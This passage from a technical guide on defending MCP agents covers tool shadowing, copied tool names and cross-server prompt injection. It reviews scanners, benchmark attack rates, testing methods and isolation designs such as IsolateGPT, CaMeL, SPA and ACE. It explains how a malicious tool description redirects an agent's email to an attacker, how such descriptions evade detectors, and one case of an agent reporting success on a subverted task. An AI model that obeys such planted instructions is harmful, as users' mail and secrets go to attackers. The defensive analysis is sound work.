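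MCPInspect flagged 18 of those 31,058 servers for suspicious descriptions, about one in 1,700, and most of the 18 were demonstrations. (The same scan found 833 servers with ordinary code flaws, such as injection vulnerabilities, which are a separate problem.)

The count of 18 servers is not an estimate of how many malicious servers exist. Li and Gao checked flagged descriptions by hand but report no such check of unflagged ones, so the number of misses is unknown. The method also can't cover remote servers with private code, or tools that a program adds to its list in a loop.

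Shaikh and Montaruli measured their scanner's misses and false alarms. It looked for typical instruction patterns, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, and the instruction patterns alone accounted for all 20. Some of the scenarios it missed had the malicious text in tool results, which no check of definitions can cover. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions (7.2%) from ten public servers. Six of the nine merely directed the model to another tool on the same server.

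Someone who connects ten servers can easily read nine alerts. At the same rate, the 12,643 tools in Microsoft's survey of two registries would produce about 900 alerts, which may be more than a registry's staff would check.

Workloft reports much better figures for its scan, which looks for signs such as invisible characters, instructions about other tools, requests for secrecy and attempts to read credentials. In November 2026 the scan caught all 20 malicious samples and flagged none of 42 real tools. But Workloft planted the malicious samples itself, so catching them is little evidence that the scan would catch attacks the company didn't anticipate. The absence of false alarms on 42 tools is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%, so it doesn't contradict the 7.2% that Shaikh and Montaruli found.

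There is less evidence for mcp-scan, the scanner from Invariant Labs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say it checks configurations and tool definitions for malicious instructions, changed tools and unsafe settings between servers. They list another scanner, MCP-Shield, as covering "tool shadowing", by which they mean imitation of a trusted tool. Shen and colleagues credit mcp-scan with covering 4 of the 38 threats in their catalogue, including name spoofing (MCP-13). They do not credit mcp-scan or the other four products in their comparison with covering hidden instructions about another server's tool (MCP-14). Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard may come closest, since it looks for attack patterns that involve several tools. Neither paper gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for mcp-scan.

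False alarms are common when a scanner judges a tool by how powerful it is. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that two scanners, Cisco AI Defense and MCPSafetyScanner, labelled honest tools as unsafe because of legitimate abilities such as reading files. *VIPER-MCP* itself had no false alarms on its set of honest servers, but it looks for exploitable code, so it does not replace reading tool descriptions.

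A scanner's alerts are more reliable for some kinds of problems than for others. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, one person checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56%. The findings were correct 79% to 93% of the time for problems with a fixed written form, such as a missing version number, but only 17% to 24% of the time for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value. Shadowing is probably also hard to detect reliably, because the harm depends on how a model interprets a sentence.

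Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (2026) compares three of them on 61,990 agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three. A publisher who advertises a clean scan may have used a lenient scanner.

Attackers can also write malicious text that passes scanners. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tool descriptions of this kind that a detector flagged as little as 0.3% of the time.

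### Problems that exist only in combination

A scanner that examines one server at a time can't find name collisions between servers. Other risky combinations of servers are harder to spot. A tool description may refer to a `send_email` tool that the user doesn't have until they connect a mail server months later. One server may be able to read private files and another to post to the web. Neither is suspicious alone, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the files by posting them online.

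The reviewer should repeat the whole comparison whenever a server joins the set, even if no hash has changed. Ten servers form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. For each new pair, the reviewer has to check the old server's text for mentions of the new server's tools, and vice versa.

Comparing the whole set can also reduce false alarms. The script ignores a server's references to its own tools, so it would pass the six honest descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged for such references, unless another server had a tool with the same name.

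### Running the same tasks with and without the new server

Nobody can predict from the text of several tool definitions alone how a model will combine them, so the second stage gives the agent the same tasks with and without the unknown server and compares the arguments it sends to the trusted tools.

1. Connect the trusted servers to test accounts with invented contacts and files. Put a unique string in each file that stands in for a secret, so that a leak is easy to find in the logs.
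2. Write tasks with a known right answer, such as an email to a given address. Some should have nothing to do with the new server, because a description can take effect without a call to its tool. Others should call the new server first and a trusted tool afterwards, to cover influence through tool results.
3. Use the host, model and settings intended for real work, and start each run in a new conversation. Alternate between runs with and without the new server, so that an unannounced model update affects both groups.
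4. Record the complete arguments of every call from the host's log or a proxy. The chat may not show them.
5. Compare recipients, file paths, commands and amounts with the right answers. Look for extra or missing calls, for optional parameters that the agent filled only when the new server was present, and for the unique strings in any call, including calls to the new server.

A host with progressive discovery may never load the new server's definitions, so the tester should check that they appear in the model's input. If they don't, the test doesn't measure the server's effect. The tester can also confirm that the logging works, for example by connecting a dummy server whose description contains an instruction to make a harmless, visible change to outgoing mail. If the agent makes the change but the comparison doesn't reveal it, the test is faulty.

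Some runs will end without an answer, and the tester should count them separately. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of attacks on three MCP products, distinguishes successful attacks from refusals and technical errors. An attack that fails because a file is missing doesn't show that the agent resisted it. How incomplete runs are counted can also change a result considerably. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, a content filter at the provider stopped dozens of runs with Claude Fable 5 before the model produced anything. They excluded those runs and reported a success rate of 0.4%, but the rate would have been 13.5% if every blocked run had been a success.

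If the agent sends even one message to an address that appears only in the new server's text, the user should reject the server. Smaller changes, such as an additional file search, can also occur by chance, so the user should compare runs with and without the server. Suppose the agent never makes this extra search in 50 runs without the server but makes it in five of 50 runs with the server. Fisher's exact test (a standard comparison of two small counts) gives a probability of 0.056 for a difference at least this large arising by chance. If the agent makes the search in six runs instead of five, the probability is 0.027, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

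### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all *n* runs is pⁿ, and the chance that it succeeds in none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For either result, an exact 95% interval excludes the values of *p* that would give that result a chance of less than 2.5%.

With five successes in five runs, the lower limit is the value for which p⁵ = 0.025:

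p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48.

The true rate is therefore probably above 48%. With no success in five runs, the upper limit follows from (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.52.

Five clean runs are thus compatible with an attack that works about half the time.

| Runs without a success | Highest rate still in the 95% interval | Chance of missing an attack that works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
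| 5 | 52% | 77% |
| 20 | 17% | 36% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% | below 0.001% |

For large *n*, the upper limit is roughly 3.7 divided by *n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700 clean runs. Even a limit of about 1% may be too high for a busy agent. At a rate of 1.2%, an agent that sends 50 emails a day would misdirect roughly one every two days.

These figures apply only to the tasks in the test, so running 60 different tasks five times each is usually more informative than running a single request 300 times. The formula is then only approximate, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. A single run of each task is also unreliable. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, the overall success rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 635 of the 9,720 individual results changed.

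A larger test can be affordable. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the average cost of a round of testing without added defences ranged from $0.11 to $0.41, depending on the product.

No number of runs can rule out an attack that is activated only by something the tasks don't contain, such as a trigger phrase or a particular victim. The result is also no longer valid once the model, the host or a definition changes.

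### What the cross-server benchmarks found

Published benchmarks give some idea of the rates a tester might encounter. Most of their attacks need only the attacker's own server. The table covers attacks that involve another server's tools, including those in *MCP SECURITY BENCH (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Date | Attack | Models or products | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
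| Wang and colleagues | August 2025 | A malicious definition makes the agent misuse a trusted tool | 20 model settings | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | A tool with a nearly identical name returns a false error | 10 models | 14.6% on average, from 0% to 35% |
| Li and colleagues | January 2026 | As in the first row, with descriptions improved by a program | 12 model settings | From 7.4% to 84.2% |
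| Yang and colleagues | February 2026 | Tool shadowing | Claude Desktop, OpenAI, Cursor | 20%, 53.3% and 6.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | February 2026 | A nearly identical tool name, or a server name that copies a trusted one | The same three | 100% on all three |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | July 2026 | One shadowing scenario | 18 models in 12 frameworks | 13.9% |

**Tools that the agent never calls.** The first benchmark in the table is closest to the email demonstration. Wang and colleagues tested 45 real servers with 353 tools, adding one malicious definition to each server's complete tool list. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a trusted tool to do the harm. In 725 cases, the attack altered an argument in a call that the user wanted. In 548, it added a call to a trusted tool when the user requested something related. In the other 224, the user asked for what the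 malicious tool claimed to do. (These add up to 1,497, but the paper gives a total of 1,348 elsewhere.) No model refused more than 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues recorded the calls without running them, and the models are now old.

Li and colleagues repeated the 548 cases that added a call with improved descriptions. The attack's success rate rose from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo but barely changed on DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% and 66.7%). A benchmark with fixed texts can therefore underestimate a determined attacker, at least for some models. Results also depend on a model's settings. The attack succeeded against Qwen3-32b in 28.8% of cases with reasoning mode off and in 69.9% with it on, so a tester should use the mode that the agent will use.

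The two benchmarks' results for copied names seem to conflict because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues gave the malicious tool the trusted tool's name plus a suffix such as `_v1`. The attack succeeded only if the model chose the copy and then followed the instructions in a false error message. GPT-5's attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that it chose the trusted tool. Even when there was no trusted tool to choose, it followed such error messages in only 1.3% of cases, so it may have called the copy often and ignored the error.

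Yang and colleagues counted the choice of the wrong tool as a success, and all three products chose wrongly in all 15 runs. By the same calculation as before, the true rate of wrong choices in their set-up was probably above 78%. They also write that Cursor seems to choose at random between similar names, which is hard to reconcile with 15 wrong choices in a row. Both benchmarks tested names that are similar but not identical, so the test with two dummy servers is still needed to check whether a host routes identical names correctly.

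Yang and colleagues tested a shadowing attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and Cursor version 2.3.29. The user's request led the agent to call a trusted tool that verifies files. When the attack succeeded, a second tool's malicious description then made the agent alter the verified result. This differs from the email demonstration, in which the agent never calls the malicious tool. The attack succeeded in 3 of 15 runs on Claude Desktop (95% interval about 4–48%), 8 of 15 on OpenAI (about 27–79%) and 1 of 15 on Cursor (about 0.2–32%). These intervals are wide, so the order of the products is uncertain.

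Cursor's low rate is also misleading. The results table counts the other 14 runs as refusals, but the paper's case study attributes them to a limit in Cursor on calling several tools in one turn. A different sequence of calls, or a later version of Cursor, might remove that protection.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran tests on 22–24 July 2026 that included several models released that year. They connected each agent to a malicious server and to a trusted server with three file tools and two web tools. The shadowing scenario succeeded in 29 of 208 runs. It worked most often (47%) in smolagents, a framework that presents tools to the model as program code.

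Their overall success rate of 22.9% includes attacks that did not cross servers. In half of the successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's web address to one of the malicious server's own tools. Only the trusted server's web tools could reach that address, and the agent used them to contact it in 742 of 9,215 completed runs, or 8%. In 255 of those runs (2.8% of the total), the request included the planted secret. The cross-server share is somewhat higher than 8%, because the agent also misused file tools without contacting the web. The published results don't break these cases down by model, so they don't show how often cross-server attacks succeeded against the most resistant models.

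Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused the exact name of a trusted tool. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks, does not start when two tools have the same name, so in those scenarios both the attack and the user's task failed before the model received anything. This explains the framework's low overall attack success rate of 16.6%. Without the 250 runs stopped this way, the rate is 25%, about the same as in most of the other frameworks.

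## Keeping servers apart

Neither reading nor testing can prove a server harmless, so a user should also limit what a bad server could do. This means keeping its text out of the context in which the model uses other servers' tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this goal context isolation and defines it as preventing what an agent learns from one server from influencing its behaviour towards another without explicit authorisation.

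### Counting the pairs

If n servers share a context, each can influence the other n − 1, giving n(n − 1) directed pairs. Splitting the servers into groups with separate contexts leaves only the pairs within each group.

| Arrangement of eight servers | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All in one context | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| Seven together, one apart | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| Two groups of four | 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 |
| Four groups of two | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 |
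| Each on its own | 0 |

The arrangement with the fewest pairs isn't always the safest. Suppose the user distrusts only the arithmetic server among the eight. Seven pairs start from it, and the other 49 matter much less. Splitting the servers into two groups of four leaves three of those seven pairs, while moving the arithmetic server out removes all seven.

An attack can also start at an honest server, which may pass on instructions from strangers. Users should therefore group servers both by who runs them and by who can write the text they return.

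*Breaking the Protocol* reports that, with one compromised server, attacks succeed more often as other servers are added. The success rate was 47.8% with the compromised server alone, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old by now, and the paper gives little detail on how the tasks changed as servers were added, so the trend is more useful than the exact rates.

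### Connecting only what a task needs

The easiest measure is to switch off every server that the current task doesn't use. With two of eight servers on, two ordered pairs of servers remain instead of 56. The host never receives the other servers' tool definitions, so they can't cause name collisions either.

If the user only wants to email Maria, the arithmetic server can stay off, and its rule about email never reaches the model. It can probably stay off for the invoice request too, because a current model can add two invoices without a tool. Keeping servers apart doesn't help when both are on, so it's worth checking whether a task needs a particular server.

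A user who switches a server off in the middle of a conversation also has to start a new conversation, because the server's earlier results are still in the context, along with anything the model wrote under their influence.

Keeping servers apart saves tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* estimates that the tool definitions from a typical set of five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. According to the same page, Claude chooses tools much less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

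To connect only the servers a task needs, the user has to know in advance which ones those are, and an agent that turns out to need another has to stop and ask. Many people will find this tedious and leave everything connected. Keeping a fixed set of servers for each kind of work, such as one set for coding and another for correspondence, takes less discipline.

### Loading definitions only when the model searches for them

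Deferred loading, the progressive discovery described earlier, automates part of this choice while all servers stay connected. Anthropic turns it on by default in its agent software, with some exceptions. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can also defer MCP servers' tools while keeping its own core tools loaded.

rulestack, in *Tool search hid 40,170 tokens from our first request*, measured the effect in Claude Code in September 2026. With deferral on, the first request of a session contained 20,819 tokens. With it off, the same request contained 60,989. The difference came from 88 tool definitions.

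No published experiment appears to have tested whether deferral reduces shadowing. The case for it is inferred from the fact that a description can't influence a model that hasn't read it, but an attacker has several ways to get the model to read the description anyway.

One way is through the server's instructions, which explain in general how to use the server. According to the documentation that rulestack quotes, Claude Code loads these at the start of every session together with the tool names. It cuts them off at 2 KB, but the email rule in Invariant's experiment is less than half that long. The arithmetic server's author could move the rule from the description of `add` to the server's instructions, and the model would read it before the user's first message.

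A server's author can also mark a tool for immediate loading with `anthropic/alwaysLoad`, a setting that Claude Code recognises in the metadata the server supplies for the tool. The server therefore partly controls the deferral that is supposed to hold it back. A reviewer who exports the definitions should look for this setting and also read the server's instructions.

The search is another weakness. By default, the search tool in Anthropic's API returns up to five matching tools, and the API expands each match into a full definition. If the user asks to email Maria, the model will search for a way to send email. A description of `add` that discusses `send_email` at length contains words that match this search, so it could be among the five results. The attack on the email tool may therefore be most likely to load when the model is about to send an email. How often this happens depends on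 the search method, and it would be easy to test.

Claude Code has a mode that loads all tool definitions at the start unless they exceed a set share of the context window. rulestack set the share to 5% with a window of a million tokens, which made the threshold 50,000 tokens. The definitions came to about 40,000, so all of them loaded. In this mode, switching to a model with a larger window can bring every description back into the context, even if the user hasn't changed the servers.

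Deferral reduces usefulness little and may even improve it. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. That is a good reason to use it, but it is not a reliable way to contain an untrusted server. It also does nothing to prevent name collisions, because the host still lists every tool.

### A separate model context for each server

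A stronger measure is to give each server, or each group of equally trusted servers, its own model context and let only small, well-defined messages pass between contexts. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built such a system, IsolateGPT, first released as SecGPT. It predates MCP and works with "apps", each with a description and some functions, much like a server with its tools.

IsolateGPT has a central part, the hub, and a separate process for each app, called a spoke. Every spoke has its own language model and memory. The invoice request would go through it roughly as follows:

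1. The hub's planner, which is a language model, reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the email app as the main app and the arithmetic app as a helper.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the email app and gives it the request and any other data it needs, with the user's permission.
3. The model in the email spoke works out that it needs a sum. It can see a list of functions that the system supports, but not which apps the user has installed, so it asks the hub for addition.
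4. The hub sends back the permitted format, here two numbers in and one number out. It then passes the request to the arithmetic spoke and the answer back to the email spoke.
5. The email spoke writes the message to Maria, and the user confirms it before it goes out.

Ordinary code handles all the messages between the hub and the spokes. The description of `add` stays in the arithmetic spoke, whose model has no email tool, and that spoke returns only a number. The rule about email therefore never reaches the model that fills in Maria's address. The arithmetic server could still return a wrong total, since the format check can't detect an incorrect number.

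Wu and colleagues tested an attack similar to the email attack. The description of a ride-hailing app, Quick Ride, included an instruction for the model to add $10 to the fare of a rival, Metro Hail. The model did so in a comparison system where both apps shared a context, but it reported both fares correctly in IsolateGPT.

Separation also helped when no app was malicious. One app's description told the model to treat every query as a prompt for fiction, and another's told it to diagnose symptoms factually. When a user of the shared system complained of fatigue and pain, the answer mixed a story with a diagnosis. IsolateGPT used only the medical app and gave an ordinary answer.

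In a larger test of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the shared system. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always contained a warning, and could continue only if the user agreed. Wu and colleagues don't report how often honest requests produce the same warning, which matters because people learn to click through warnings that are usually wrong. An exchange between two spokes needs consent at three points unless the user has granted a standing permission, so even the invoice request could produce several dialogs.

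The published overhead is under 30% for about three-quarters of the test queries. These results understate the overhead for people with several servers, because 62 of the 103 queries used one app or none.

| Type of query | Number of queries | Average time, shared context | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
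| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Queries that used several apps took roughly twice as long. Model fees were 1.85 times as high on a sample of the queries. These tests used GPT-4 and an unoptimised prototype that started every spoke from scratch, so a modern version should be faster, though each extra model would still add time for reading and planning. Both systems got 95% of final answers right on the queries where apps exchanged data.

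The weak point is the hub. Its planner reads the description of every available app, and Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted those descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on the system using the same two ride-hailing apps. In one, QuickRide's description included a command to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner did so, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare. In another, QuickRide returned instructions as its result, and a model in the hub read them and reported an inflated fare for MetroHail. Separation had prevented that outcome when the instructions were in the description.

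IsolateGPT stops some shadowing but not all. According to Li and colleagues, the hub keeps only a list of apps from the planner's output. The rule in `add` could therefore affect which apps take part, but it has no obvious way to change Maria's address. Li and colleagues demonstrated their attacks but did not report success rates.

A user can get much of the benefit without special software by opening two sessions of a host, one with only the arithmetic server and one with the email server. The user asks the first session for the total and types it into the second. A host that can start sub-agents could do the same automatically, provided each sub-agent has only its own servers' tools and returns a number or another value that code can check. A sub-agent that returns free text can pass on an attacker's instructions.

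Separate contexts don't confine a program that runs on the user's machine. IsolateGPT also restricts which system calls each spoke's process can make and which internet domain it can contact. Two sessions on one laptop have no such restrictions unless the user adds a sandbox.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

In the designs described so far, a model decides each step after reading the last result. The model can instead write the whole plan first, from the user's request, and leave code that can't change the plan to carry it out. A malicious tool result may then supply a false value, but it can't add a step.

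CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known design of this type. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes it as a pair of models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the values that the tools return. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, for instance to extract a date from an email, but can't change the program. The system also records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the system checks these records against that tool's policy. A policy for `send_email` could require the recipient's address to come from the user.

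Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, has a simpler and stricter rule. Every value x has a confidentiality level C(x) and a trust level I(x). Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

The destination must be cleared for the source's level of confidentiality, and the source must meet the level of trust the destination requires. When the system combines several values, the result gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

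This rule can block the legitimate invoice request. The total comes from the arithmetic server, so it has a low trust level. If `send_email` requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan before any tool runs, even though the total would be correct and Maria's address came from the user. Lowering the requirement for `send_email` would let the email through, but it would also allow an untrusted value to be used as the recipient, because the rule sets one requirement for all the call's arguments. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work. CaMeL's policies for individual tools can already treat arguments differently, but someone has to write those policies correctly.

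The larger shadowing problem is that, in SPA's standard mode, the planner reads the names and descriptions of all installed tools before it writes the plan. If it follows the rule in `add`, it will write the attacker's address into the plan as the recipient. SPA gives fixed text in a plan the same labels as the user's request, so the address would count as trusted and pass every later check. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that malicious descriptions can influence planning in this mode.

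### Planning without the installed descriptions

*ACE* avoids this by hiding the installed tools from the planner. For the invoice request, a model given only the user's words would invent two abstract tools, say `AddNumbers` and `SendEmail`, and write a short program that adds the amounts and sends the total to Maria. A second stage looks for installed tools that can fill these roles. It judges each possible match separately, so the description of `add` can't affect how it judges the email provider's `send_email`. The system then checks the flow of data and runs each tool in its own container.

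The rule about email now comes too late, because the program already contains Maria's address. The remaining risk is that a malicious tool could imitate a legitimate one by describing itself as a way to send email, so that ACE selects it for the `SendEmail` role. When several tools fit, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges. The tools' developers declare those privileges themselves, so an attacker who declares very few could have an advantage.

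| Design | Which model reads the installed descriptions | What the email rule in `add` could change |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | The hub's planner, and each app's own model | Which apps take part, but probably not the recipient |
| f-secure | The planner | The plan, including the recipient |
| CaMeL | Apparently the planner | The plan, including the recipient |
| SPA, standard mode | The planner | The plan, and the false address counts as trusted |
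| SPA, abstract mode | A matching step after planning | Which tool fills a role |
| ACE | A matching step after planning | Which tool fills a role |

f-secure also separates planning from execution, but Li and colleagues note that it treats descriptions as reliable. Girrens and Wang credit ACE with extending the separation to tool descriptions, and the entry for CaMeL follows from their account. A product advertised as protecting against prompt injection "by design" may belong in any of these rows, so a buyer should ask what its planner reads.

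Hiding the descriptions can have serious drawbacks. Girrens and Wang ran SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking.

| SPA setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and data-flow rules | 29.0% | 0% |
| Fixed plan, descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0% |
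| Fixed plan, descriptions hidden, data-flow rules | 6.7% | 0% |

With the data-flow rules on, SPA rejected about 53% of runs in the standard mode, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. With the descriptions hidden, about three-quarters of runs stopped because the system found no installed tool to match an invented one. A stronger model might match tools better. SPA also never revises a failed plan, which makes runs harder to complete.

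The column of attack rates is little evidence about shadowing, because the attacks came only through tool results. A fixed plan alone stopped almost all of them, so on this benchmark the data-flow rules removed the last 0.4% and lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. Those rules would matter more against an attacker who plants a false account number without changing the plan.

ACE did much better in its own evaluation on the InjecAgent benchmark, where its best configuration completed 75.2% of tasks and none of 1,054 attacks succeeded. But InjecAgent's tasks are simpler, and its attacks also come through tool results, so the only evidence that ACE resists malicious tool descriptions is its structure and a single demonstration. ACE also handles only one request at a time and never lets a language model interpret a tool's output, which excludes many ordinary tasks.

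Little of this is available to people connecting MCP servers today. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, called for stricter boundaries and data-flow controls between servers in April 2025. More than a year later, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote that neither capability-based security nor isolation modelled on operating systems had been built for MCP specifically. The nearest equivalent is AttestMCP, a prototype extension from *Breaking the Protocol* that adds signed certificates and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. The certificates confirm a server's identity and declared capabilities, but not that its descriptions are accurate.

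### What separation does to useful work

The main objection to keeping servers apart is that people connect several servers to use them together, and an agent that can't carry anything from one to another is hardly better than separate apps. Claude Code's documentation, for example, suggests updating an email template to match designs posted in Slack.

*Breaking the Protocol* put numbers on the trade-off:

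| Separation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve each flow of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow of data at all | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user looks worthwhile, since it halved the attack rate and lowered task completion by about seven points. But the result depends on who answered the prompts and how carefully, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper is also inconsistent about its own defence, AttestMCP, which asks the user by default but is elsewhere credited with the 8.7% result for full separation. The attacks came through fetched content, tool results and sampling, so the table doesn't show how well any of these settings protects against a malicious description. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding unapproved transfers between servers reduced task completion less, but it only lowered the attack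 rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

IsolateGPT matched the shared system's accuracy without these losses, but it keeps a channel between apps. When Wu and colleagues timed it, software granted every permission automatically. Full separation closes that channel, so every task that needs it fails.

Whether a task still works when servers are kept apart depends on what data must pass between them. Comparing fares from two ride-hailing apps requires none, because the user can ask each app separately and look at both answers. A task also works if the only data passed is a value that can be checked, such as an invoice total, a date or an order number. Checking the format is not enough for some values, such as an email address from an untrusted document, which may be well formed but belong to an attacker. Drafting invitations to ten users is safe in this respect if the user typed the addresses, but less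 so if the agent found them in a shared spreadsheet.

Keeping servers apart is harder when free text has to pass between them. A fixed plan can forward a report from one server through another, as long as the policy allows untrusted text in an email body and the user has chosen the recipient. The template task needs more than a fixed plan, because a model has to interpret the Slack messages and the designs before it can edit anything. A quarantined model could interpret them and return a new template, which a person should read before anyone uses it.

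Some tasks are impossible under strict separation because they require text from one server to determine what the agent does with another. Claude Code's documentation, for example, describes agents that react to Telegram messages or other outside events. A legitimate message to such an agent has the same form as an attack, so blocking all instructions from Telegram would also block the task. The user can still limit the damage an attack could do by choosing what else the agent can access. If the agent can only read Telegram messages and add calendar entries, someone who deceives it can do limited damage, so the servers for email, files and payments should stay in another context.

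## Watching calls and removing a server

A user who has limited what an agent can reach still needs to notice when someone has deceived it. Shadowing makes this hard because every call in the log can look normal.

### What a redirected email leaves in the log

Suppose the rule in `add` worked, and the agent sent the attacker a message meant for Maria. The host's log contains a successful call to `send_email` on the email provider's server, and perhaps no call to `add`. The email provider received a valid request from a logged-in user. The address was new to this account, but people often write to new addresses.

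The evidence is in the arguments, and it means something only to a reader who also has the user's request. These signs are worth looking for:

- A recipient, account number or file path that the user didn't mention and the task doesn't explain.
- The same unexpected value in several unrelated calls. The rule in Invariant Labs' experiment covered all mail, so requests to write to five different people would have produced five messages to one address.
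- An optional parameter that the agent doesn't normally fill, such as the blind-copy field in an example from Shen and colleagues.
- Text that has no place in the message, such as another person's email address in the body, or a long run of spaces with something after it. Invariant's demonstrations produced both.
- A condition that contradicts the request. In a test in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a user asked for everyone with access to door C, and hidden instructions made the agent search for everyone whose door was *not* C. The agent reported success.

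Ordinary model errors can produce most of these signs, so they justify an investigation but don't prove an attack. Rules about the order of calls can be even less specific to attacks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector that flagged harmless sessions exactly when the agent recalled something from memory before sending a message. Under one test condition, it flagged 57.6% of harmless sessions, because some models routinely look up a fact before they write.

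### Checks before the call

It is better to catch the wrong address before the mail goes out. The host is best placed to do this because it has the user's words, the list of connected servers and the complete call.

The host should first resolve the tool name to exactly one currently connected server, and refuse the call if it finds none or several. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* points out that MCP has no mechanism that cryptographically ties a tool to its provider. The host's own table is therefore the only reliable link between a tool and its provider. This check stops misrouting and calls to removed tools, but it doesn't catch shadowed calls.

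The host can then compare sensitive arguments with what the user said. It receives the user's messages separately from all other text, so ordinary code can check whether an address appears in them, or whether the user's address book lists it under a name the user mentioned. If a language model makes the comparison instead, it shouldn't be given the tool definitions, because the story about the proxy might influence it too.

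Fixed rules don't depend on the request. They might limit mail to certain recipients, payments to a certain amount or file access to one folder. They belong in the code of the host or a proxy, because the model may not follow a rule in the system prompt.

Finally, the host can show a person the complete call for approval. The dialog should wrap long text and mark long runs of spaces so that no text is hidden past the right edge. The host must also run exactly the call that the person approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool name and parameters when it asks for approval, then executes the saved copy.

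### One email through the checks

The table shows three calls to `mail_send_email`. In the first two, the user asked the agent to email the invoice total to Maria. In the third, the user asked it to email the total to the billing contact named on the invoice, who works for a new customer.

| Check | To `maria@client.example` | To `relay@proxy.example` | To `billing@newcustomer.example` |
|---|---|---|---|
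| Does the name belong to one current server? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the recipient match the user's words? | Yes, through the address book | No | No, the user never typed the address |
| Is the recipient on the permitted list? | Yes | No | No, the customer is new |
| What can a person see in the full call? | Maria's address | An address that isn't Maria's | An address to compare with the invoice |

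A strict rule blocks both the call to the proxy, which is the attack, and the call to the new customer, which is legitimate. The host could instead ask the user about such calls. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent library LangChain lets a person approve a call, reject it or edit its parameters before it runs, so a user who spots a wrong recipient can correct it and still send the mail.

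These checks have gaps. A rule that permits a whole domain is weak if anyone can open an account there. An attacker could also leave the recipient unchanged and alter the bank details in the message, which are much harder to compare with a one-line request.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, tested a more flexible check called AuthorityFlow. It uses a language model to decide from the user's request which sources may set which arguments, and fixes that decision before examining the call. It then traces each argument to its source and blocks the call if that source lacked authority over the argument. The user's request about the billing contact would give the invoice authority over the recipient, so the legitimate mail could go through.

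They ran 144 tasks, each with and without an attack that aimed to change an argument while leaving the intended action alone. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls with those from a masked second run | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
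| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |

CaMeL's policies blocked almost every attack but also more than half of the legitimate work. A version of AuthorityFlow that gave each source the same authority in every task blocked many legitimate calls, and task completion fell from 82.6% to 59.7%. The attack success rate barely changed, at 7.6%.

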